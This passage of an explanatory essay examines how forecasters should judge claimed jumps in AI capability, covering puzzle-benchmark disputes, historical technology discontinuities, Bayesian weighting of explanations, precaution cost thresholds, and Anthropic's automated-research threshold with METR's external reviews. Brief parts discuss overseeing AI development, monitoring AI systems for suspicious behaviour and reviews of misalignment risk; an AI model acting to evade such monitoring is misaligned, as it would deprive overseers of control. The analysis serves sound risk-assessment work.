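The token limit makes 13 disks impossible, but the models were already failing at about ten, which takes only around 10,000 tokens. So Lawsen's objection explains the failures on the hardest puzzles but not the collapse itself. All-or-nothing scoring explains more of the collapse, since a model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves would still fail most ten-disk puzzles. Lawsen also showed that models could write a short program to solve 15 disks, but this is weak evidence because the program is in many textbooks. He later said the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes.

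His objection about the river puzzle was much stronger. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, but the study had counted models as failing when they didn't find one. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Given only solvable versions of the river puzzle, models handled more than 100 pairs. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work through it a few moves at a time, so part of Apple's result was real.

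But Apple's result was about particular models used in a particular way. In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that their system had solved a 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that was already available when Apple's paper came out. The system gave the model a strategy, asked for one move at a time and took a vote among several answers. Most of the improvement therefore came from elicitation.

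Newer models also do better at related puzzles without such help. In the Tower of London, the player rearranges balls on pegs in as few moves as possible. GPT-5.5 solved 37% of these puzzles when answering immediately, and GPT-6 Astra solved 70%. These puzzles are short, so the results are weak evidence about thousand-move solutions. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are better evidence against a fundamental barrier, since they required long chains of reasoning that nobody had supplied.

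### Signs of a wrongful dismissal

No result could pass the test with six pairs and a three-person boat. Such tests can be hard to spot because an impossible question looks much like a difficult one. In physics, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32% on CritPt, a benchmark of research problems, and 47% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, which suggested that AI was still well below the level of a graduate student. But Sous (2026) reports in *Is Physics Dead?* that physicists who regraded leading benchmarks found broken evaluations and models close to the maximum score.

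Suppose 40% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong. A model that solves every problem will then score about 60%, and going from 80% to 100% true accuracy will raise its score by only 12 points. Before treating a low score as a limit on AI capability, a forecaster should find out whether any expert or system has ever scored much higher. Even a corrected score doesn't measure every weakness. Sous writes that models working on a research project still forget earlier results and often struggle to choose the next step.

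People can also dismiss an advance because they are judging AI by an older model. In spring 2026 the physicist Suvrat Raju gave a leading model a problem whose solution he had never published, and it got the answer wrong. He and a colleague then collected more unpublished problems, each about a day's work for a top physicist. In September the leading models solved about 60% of them. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90% by the time the set was complete. Anyone still citing the failed attempt in November would have been describing a model about six months old. Statements about what AI can't do should therefore include the model's name and the date of the test.

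The phrase "it is only X" is another warning sign when used against a claim about the level of AI capability. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down under a smooth external force. TVP World reports that the system used roughly 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, the equivalent of one agent working nonstop for 100 years. A critic could reasonably call this brute force and ask how much the next such proof will cost, but the problem would still be solved.

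The objection "It only looked up the answers" is different, because it was a good reason to reject the October 2025 claim. If the answers were already in print, GPT-5 hadn't solved anything new. To tell the two kinds of objection apart, a forecaster can assume the objection is true and ask whether the system still did something no system had done before. If it did, the objection applies to the attribution or trend claim, and the level claim stands.

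## Turning the checks into a forecast and a safety decision

A forecaster who has run all six checks will seldom be certain which explanation is right. The new model's lead may have held up on a fresh test, but nobody can tell whether the trend has changed until more models come out. A company or government may have to decide on precautions before then. The forecaster can give each explanation a probability, revise the probabilities as results arrive, and work out which precautions have benefits that outweigh their drawbacks.

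### How often technologies have jumped

The starting probabilities should come from something other than the announcement, such as the history of technology. AI Impacts examined 38 trends, including ship size, bridge spans and the strength of chess programs, and compared each new record with what the earlier ones predicted. Twelve of the trends (32%) had at least one jump that represented a century or more of progress and was clearly outside the earlier trend. Such jumps made up only 1.4% of new data points. One was nuclear weapons, which were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight.

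AI Impacts found that AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, fell short of even the ten-year threshold for a moderate jump, although it is a famous example of a sudden advance in AI. That finding rests on only two years of earlier contest results, which is very little for a trend line. The choice of curve also matters. AI Impacts found eleven jumps of ten years or more in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships when it assumed linear or exponential growth, and none when it used a hyperbola.

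AI Impacts chose trends in which it thought a jump was likely, so it regards its figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He considered 12 of the discontinuities big and guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter definition, which makes 4 out of 50, or 8%. His guess of a third was reasonable, because AI Impacts had studied eight of the technologies on his list and found a large, robust jump in three.

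Sempere's list also has a selection problem. Wikipedia's editors are presumably more likely to remember technologies that changed something suddenly than ones that improved a little every year, even though they weren't looking for jumps. Sempere also relied on his own judgment, mostly after reading the Wikipedia articles, and suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. For AI, he raised the probability of a large, robust discontinuity to about 30%, but admitted he had no principled method for the adjustment.

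Neither study converts easily into an annual rate for AI. The trends in AI Impacts' study averaged 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, or a 0.1% annual chance of one. But in the first half of 2026, new models set records on the Epoch Capabilities Index about every 45 days, or about eight times a year. If each record has a 1.4% chance of being a large jump, the annual chance is about 11%, roughly a hundred times higher. The first figure is based on the assumption that jumps depend on the passage of time, and the second on the assumption that they depend on the number of attempts. We can't determine from the historical data which assumption is right for AI.

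These jumps are also far larger than any forecasters have recently had to judge. At 14 points a year, ten years of progress on the index would be 140 points, whereas Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's own trend. A forecaster deciding whether a five-month lead is real will learn more from the survival fractions in reruns, provided the claims are similar.

AI Impacts' cases are more useful as evidence that a jump and a trend break can happen at the same time. In 1987 a new superconductor raised the record temperature by the equivalent of 140 years of progress. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. The Fairey Delta 2 aircraft was 19 years ahead of the airspeed trend in 1956, and annual growth in airspeed then rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour.

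### Whether the past is a guide to AI

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who debated the question in 2021, disagree about how far such rates apply to AI. Christiano thinks the historical record is a good guide because many well-funded groups are trying to improve AI. He argues that before anyone builds a system that transforms the economy, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. He expects large jumps mainly in neglected fields, where few people have tried the obvious improvements. He thinks AI progress could still become extremely fast, but that the acceleration would be visible in the curves as it happened.

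Yudkowsky gives the record much less weight. He argues that people often find a smooth curve only after the event, and that the curve may measure something other than the ability that matters. His best-known example is human intelligence: our ancestors' brains changed gradually, yet humans reached the Moon and chimpanzees made no progress toward it. He also expects progress to depart from past rates once AI can improve AI, because those rates reflect only the work of human researchers.

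Their main disagreement is therefore about whether a small improvement in a system can produce an enormous change in what it can do, without useful intermediate stages. Nuclear weapons partly support both views. The jump in energy per unit of weight was enormous, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar. Its evidence on cost was weak, however. Gradual improvement can also shock people who weren't following it. European ships improved over centuries, but people in other parts of the world encountered all those improvements at once.

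Christiano and Yudkowsky compared forecasts on one question, whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. The gold-medal scores of July 2025 were therefore at least twice as likely under Yudkowsky's forecast as under Christiano's. Someone who had thought the two equally reliable should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. That is a modest change, and both had considered the result unlikely.

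### Three explanations for a high score

Suppose the record has been rising by 14 points a year and a new model scores 6 points above the trend line. The forecaster considers three explanations:

- **Artefact.** The model would be on the old line in a fair test. Leaked questions, unequal tools or luck produced the 6 points.
- **One-off gain.** The model really is 6 points above the line. Later models will improve at the old rate and stay 6 points above it.
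- **Trend break.** The model really is 6 points above the line, and the record will now rise by 28 points a year.

The 6 points can be real even if the developers have credited the wrong cause.

Suppose the forecaster gives the three explanations weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. These are invented for illustration.

| Explanation | Weight | Height above the old line after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact | 0.3 | 0 |
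| One-off gain | 0.5 | 6 |
| Trend break | 0.2 | 6 + 14 = 20 |

The expected height is 0.5 × 6 + 0.2 × (6 + 14) = 7 points. At the old rate of 14 points a year, that is six months of progress.

The forecast is higher than the announced gain of 6 points, even though the forecaster has discounted that gain. The expected true lead today is only 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 points, a discount of 1.8. But the 20% chance that the record will gain another 14 points on the old line over the next year adds 2.8. A forecaster who only discounted the announced gain would predict too little progress.

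### How the checks move the weights

The forecaster uses Bayes' rule to update the weights after each result. This means estimating how likely the result would be under each explanation, multiplying each explanation's weight by that probability, and dividing each product by their total so that the new weights add up to 1.

For example, people write fresh questions and the new model keeps its lead. The forecaster thinks this had a 20% chance if the gain was an artefact and an 80% chance otherwise. Multiplying the old weights by these chances gives 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which add up to 0.62. Dividing by 0.62 gives new weights of 0.10, 0.65 and 0.26. The chance of an artefact has fallen by two-thirds, but the ratio between the other two explanations is unchanged, because a fresh test doesn't measure the growth rate.

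The table gives an invented result for each of the six checks. Every row starts again from 0.3 for an artefact, 0.5 for a one-off gain and 0.2 for a trend break, and the numbers are always in that order.

| Result of the check | Chance of this result | New weights | Expected height after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Older models catch up when they get the same tools | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.60, 0.33, 0.07 | 3.3 |
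| 2. A thorough search finds no stronger rival | 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.19, 0.58, 0.23 | 8.1 |
| 3. An older method catches up after equal tuning | 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.34, 0.57, 0.09 | 5.2 |
| 4. The lead survives on fresh questions | 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.10, 0.65, 0.26 | 9.0 |
| 5. Most of the gain came from a single large increase in compute | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.15, 0.75, 0.10 | 6.5 |
| 6. Three months later, the next record-holder is 9 points above the old line | 0.00, 0.43, 0.98 | 0.00, 0.52, 0.48 | 12.7 |

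The third result is mainly evidence against a trend break. If tuning an old method can match the new one, the new method probably doesn't add a source of progress, although its score may be real.

The forecaster can calculate the chances in the sixth row instead of guessing them. After three months, the next model should be 6 points above the old line if there was a one-off gain and 9.5 points above it if the trend has broken. Epoch AI's prediction interval implies that models scatter around their trend with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Each figure in the row is the height at 9 points of a normal curve centered on the predicted gain, relative to the curve's peak. A model 9 points above the old line is a little over twice as likely after a trend break as after a one-off gain. If the next model had been only 6 points above the line, the chance of a trend break would have fallen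 to 11%.

The forecaster shouldn't apply all six rows as though they were independent. If leaked questions explain why the older models did worse, the first and fourth checks may detect the same fault, and counting both would exaggerate the evidence. A company is likely to call its model a breakthrough under any of the three explanations, so the word "breakthrough" shouldn't change the weights.

### When the average hides the danger

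In the example, the record will probably end up near 0, 6 or 20 points above the old line. For safety, the difference between these outcomes matters more than their probability-weighted average of 7 points.

Suppose a dangerous ability appears at 28 points above today's trend line, and the safeguards against it take 12 months to build. The record will reach that level in 24 months if the recent gain was an artefact, about 19 months if it was a one-off, and a little over 9 months if it was a trend break. There is a 20% chance of a trend break, in which case the safeguards will be almost three months late. The average forecast hides this risk because, using the original weights, it is between 18 and 19 months, about half a year more than the safeguards need.

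The three explanations also leave out a worse possibility, that the rate keeps rising. Cotra argued in November 2026 that this could happen if AI is already accelerating AI research, and she estimated how much help researchers must be getting for Anthropic's progress to have doubled:

1. Progress comes from training compute and from better algorithms. If compute hasn't sped up, algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast as before.
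2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from compute for experiments. If the two are equally important, researchers' work must have sped up by the square of that figure, about four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more help, perhaps ten times in all.

If the next models speed up the research again, the rate will rise above double. Cotra wrote that a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Her figure of ten is a rough guess that depends on the second step. It lies between the gains implied by Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview (about 40) and Todd's (about six).

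Cotra noted that her estimate fits the speedup of about 12 times that Anthropic's staff had reported from their best internal model. But Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the staff gave these estimates as emoji reactions in informal polls, and that METR treated them as very loose evidence.

A forecaster who takes Cotra's argument seriously can split the trend break into two cases, giving a probability of 0.15 to the rate doubling once and 0.05 to it doubling again after six months. A second doubling would put the record 34 points above the old line after a year. Adding this case raises the expected height above the line only from 7 points to 7.7, but there is now a 5% chance that the dangerous ability arrives in less than eight months.

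### Acting on a claim that is probably false

A precaution is worth taking if p × H > C, where p is the probability that it will be needed, H is the harm it would then avoid, and C is its cost. To justify acting, p must therefore be greater than C/H.

Suppose extra security would cost a company $10 million, and would prevent $200 million of harm if the trend has broken but be useless otherwise. The security is worth buying if the probability of a trend break is above 10/200, or 5%. The forecaster in the example puts that probability at 20%, so the expected benefit is $40 million. The company should buy the security, even though it will probably turn out not to have been needed.

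H is the harm that the precaution would prevent, which may be much less than the harm the AI could do. If the security would stop only a tenth of the attacks it was meant to stop, H falls to $20 million and the threshold rises to 50%. People who argue for a precaution by describing a catastrophe therefore also need to explain why the precaution would prevent it.

Under the rule, a forecaster needs to estimate how likely it is that progress has sped up. Saying that it probably hasn't may be enough to win an argument, but that could mean a 2% chance that it has or a 40% chance, and a company whose threshold is 5% needs to know which.

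### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company meets the threshold for automated AI research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost (within a factor of five). It also meets the threshold if the rate of progress doubles, as described in the opening section, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. The baseline rate must cover at least three generations of models.

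Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If efficiency and compute together normally grow 9-fold in a year, at a doubled rate they grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Anthropic revised the definition after readers pointed out that "doubling" could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity, a much easier condition to meet.

The threshold's wording suits a decision where acting late is worse than acting early. Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" the doubling, and automation only has to be a plausible cause. Requiring proof of the cause would make the threshold nearly useless, because METR's estimate of AI's share in the acceleration is a guess.

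Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met in a financial filing on 10 November. The company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the filing is about where the research is heading.

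Benchmark scores appear only after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for them to confirm an acceleration will decide late. Zinner points out that Anthropic warned in its first filing in October that it might notice an acceleration only afterwards, and added a week later that this had already happened.

Acting on expectations makes the decision harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expects and when. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, had already concluded on 6 November, from the public evidence, that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

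### What METR's reviews found

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much a safety conclusion depends on the quality of the probabilities behind it. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its automated tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with the survey.

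The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. Even if everyone answered honestly, the survey can't help decide whether to take a precaution with a threshold of 5%.

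Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five, and four of them ended up below 50%. The fifth never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but pointed out that following up only the more worrying answers can bias the result downwards. Anthropic also told employees in the survey's title and introduction that it would use the survey to help rule the threshold out.

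METR also objected that full automation is the wrong thing to rule out. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction, research could speed up enormously, and the survey's main question would not detect the change.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. By the time of the review, METR had run its own tests on Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research. Such a report would be likely if the model had that ability, so the absence of one is evidence that it doesn't. There is no such evidence from public use for a model that only Anthropic's employees can use. A company can therefore be least sure about its newest models, which it also uses to help build their successors.

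The same gap appeared in June, when METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The tests couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results, and a little extra information from Anthropic, were consistent with the existing trend. Using the trend as a prior was sensible, but it is less safe when the trend may have changed, because the forecaster is then using the old rate in place of the test that would have revealed a new one.

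In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and thought the public version understated the acceleration.

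Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July, the date the report covers, but METR called a crossing plausible. These views are compatible, since a person who gives something, say, a 40% chance leans against it and still finds it plausible. But "less than two" tells readers only that the best guess was below the threshold, and a government deciding on precautions would need the probability of a crossing.

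The strength of a review as evidence also depends on what the reviewer was allowed to see and publish. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review of another part of the August report as relatively lightweight, because they worked from the report alone. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, and a favourable review is weaker evidence when the company could have blocked an unfavourable one. In this case Anthropic made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues kept all their conclusions.

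METR had far more access for the later review of the section on automated research, and it was allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. The findings of that review deserve more weight, despite the redactions.

### The cost of constant alarm

A company that acts whenever the chance of danger is at least 5% will often respond to false alarms. If it acts on 20 claims that each have a 5% chance of being true, it should expect 19 of them to be false. Each false alarm costs money and may lead employees, customers and governments to take the next warning less seriously.

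A company can partly account for these effects by including them in the cost. If a public warning would cost $10 million in direct expenses and the company values the lost credibility at $20 million, then C is $30 million. With $200 million of harm at stake, the threshold rises from 5% to 15%. Private measures, such as keeping better records or writing harder tests, barely reduce public credibility, so a company can reasonably take them at a much lower probability than a public warning would require.

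A pause in development is at the other extreme. In its policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A unilateral pause might then prevent little harm or even add to it, while the developer would give up a great deal. This argument is convenient for a company that would rather not pause, and it is weaker for a developer with a long lead. But it is a reason to judge each precaution separately, since the benefit of monitoring one's own AI systems depends much less on what competitors do.

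Anthropic's planned response at the threshold is mostly of this second kind. The company intends to keep and analyze records of all critical AI development, look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, systematically assess alignment, and start ambitious security research. It separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but doesn't promise to follow them alone. Anthropic also suggests that earlier thresholds with less demanding measures may be sensible.

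Taking the cheap, reversible steps first can be better than either ignoring the claim or responding in full. Suppose a complete security programme costs $40 million and would avoid $150 million of harm if the trend has broken. The programme is worth its cost only if the probability of a break is above about 27%. At 20%, the expected benefit is $30 million, so starting the whole programme today would lose $10 million on average.

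The company could instead spend $4 million on preparations, such as hiring a few specialists and drawing up plans, and set a review for when the next record-holder appears in three months. It would decide now to go ahead with the programme if that model scores at least 8 points above the old line. Using the same figures as before, there is about a 24% chance of such a score, which would raise the probability of a trend break to about 61%. The programme's expected benefit would then be $91 million, well above its cost. If the score is lower, the probability falls to about 7% and the company stops after spending $4 million.

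On average, this plan is worth about $8 million more than doing nothing, assuming the preparations make up for the three months' delay and nothing dangerous happens in the meantime.

The company should set the rule beforehand, including the measure, the score and the review date, because under commercial pressure it may otherwise find a reason to ask for more data. The review should take place when employees start using a new model rather than when the public does. Brinsa notes that METR found the date of internal availability especially useful in its work at Anthropic, since a model can already be helping to develop its successor before outsiders know it exists. Temporary measures should end at the review unless the company has a reason to renew them, so that it doesn't keep paying for a response to a false alarm.

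Some precautions have to start before the review. In the earlier example, the safeguards take 12 months to build, and a trend break would bring the danger in a little over nine. If the company waits three months for the next model, the safeguards would then be almost six months late instead of almost three. It should start the slowest parts of the work at once, even if the probability of a trend break is only 20%, and leave for the review only the parts that can still be finished in time.
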